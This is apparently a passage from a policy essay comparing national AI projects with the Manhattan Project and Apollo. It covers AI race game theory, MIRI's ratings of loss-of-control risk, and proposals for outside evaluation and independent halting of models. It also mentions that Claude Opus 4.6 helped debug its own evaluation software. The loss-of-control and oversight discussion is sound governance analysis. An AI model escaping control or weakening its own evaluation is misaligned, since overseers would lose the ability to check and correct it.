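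Private ownership also affects who makes the decisions. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares the heads of AI companies, who decide when to release a model, with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear strike. A national project would move some of these decisions into government and could also improve security. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), RAND found that without state help, companies might be unable to protect their models from determined governments.

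But *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) warns that a national project would concentrate power and could undermine democracy. It proposes a US-led partnership of companies and allied governments, which would be less secure than a national project but more secure than a company. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies, objects to the historical comparisons themselves because they make any limit on those companies look unpatriotic. The commission's plan is open to this objection because it would send public money to the leading companies.

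### Do rivals help or harm?

Fear of a German bomb gave the Manhattan Project its urgency, and Gagarin's flight helped win money for Apollo. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes the country as in a race it intends to win. Opponents of a national AI project think a race would do more harm this time.

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and his co-authors wrote that a Manhattan Project for AI "assumes that rivals will acquiesce" (Fortune, 2025). They expected rivals to take hostile countermeasures. Hatz explains that they propose instead that countries deter one another by threatening to attack AI infrastructure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

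*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses game theory to argue that an AI race is self-defeating. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, both sides prefer mutual restraint, and each races only if it expects the other to. The scores below are made up to show the difference.

| Your choice | Your score if the rival holds back | Your score if the rival races |
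|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 1 |
| Race, in a trust dilemma | 3 | 1 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, then in the trust dilemma holding back scores 4*p* on average and racing scores 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above one half. The trust dilemma differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in the value of racing alone. Katzke and Futerman think that racing is a bad bet even for the country in front, because that country could start a war, lose control of its AI or damage its own democracy. A government that was confident of controlling its AI would see a prisoner's dilemma and race. The dispute therefore again depends on whether anyone knows how to align AI.

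*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates an American national project as a high risk for war, loss of control and a harmful regime becoming permanent. It gives today's light regulation the same rating for loss of control, so in Barnett and Scher's view a national project would not fix the main problem. The ratings are judgements, and Barnett and Scher's institute, MIRI, has long warned about extinction. They want governments to build the ability to halt advanced AI, and eventually to halt it. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* also recommends a date, but as a delay, with humanity holding off superintelligence until 2040 and making all AI research public.

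Chessen and Martell think that presenting AI as a peaceful scientific effort would reduce the risk of conflict. But Kennedy saw Apollo mainly as a contest, and the Soviet Union could tolerate losing because an American Moon landing did not threaten its survival. A rival that expected AGI to give America a decisive military advantage would not be reassured by hearing the project described as peaceful science.

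Secrecy might not preserve a lead either. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who uses Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue that rival AI teams would stay close behind, leaving little time for safety work. Hatz also describes a model in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous and safety research can backfire by encouraging developers to release immature systems sooner. The older programmes offer little evidence about close races, since Germany was far from building a bomb and the Soviet Moon rocket never worked. AI researchers interviewed for *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) said that companies were already racing too fast for safety work to keep up.

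### Could an AI programme stop after an accident?

After the Apollo 1 fire in January 1967, NASA flew no astronauts for more than twenty months. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, an essay posted online in 2026, argues that the pause helped NASA reach the Moon. It urges AI companies to copy Apollo's staged reviews, in which each mission had to meet set criteria before the next could fly.

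The essay contrasts this with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986. Engineers had found damage to its rocket seals on earlier flights, but managers came to accept the damage because no flight had failed. The essay likens this to AI companies giving outside testers only days to assess a model. It also notes that Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was evaluating the model.

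These are reasonable worries, but the essay's account of Apollo is too flattering.

| The essay's claim | The record |
|---|---|
| NASA skipped no step | It cut test flights, and put a crew on the third Saturn V after the second had malfunctioned |
| Independent organisations checked the work | NASA investigated the fire itself, and its general manager decided whether missions had succeeded |
| NASA halted Apollo for twenty months | It stopped only crewed flights, and launched two Saturn Vs and a lunar module without crews |
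| The Soviet Union did not pause | After the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died in April 1967, it flew no crew for eighteen months |

The pause also set NASA back less than the essay implies, because Webb had left two years of schedule margin. No other American organisation was trying to reach the Moon, so none could overtake NASA during the pause. An AI company that stopped for twenty months would probably lose customers and staff to competitors. A long pause is much more likely if a government or an agreement between companies imposes it on all of them.

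The essay's proposals do not depend on its account of history. It proposes giving outside evaluators at least 60 working days with each leading model, compared with the 20 that a European code recommends, and giving an independent body the power to halt a company's progress. Anyone could check whether a company had allowed 60 days. The halting body would have a harder job than NASA's reviewers, who could see whether a lander had docked. It would have to judge whether a model was safe without an agreed test, and it would need good access to do so. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Huo, 2026) reports that Sam Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but that OpenAI's pilot programme appears much more restrictive.
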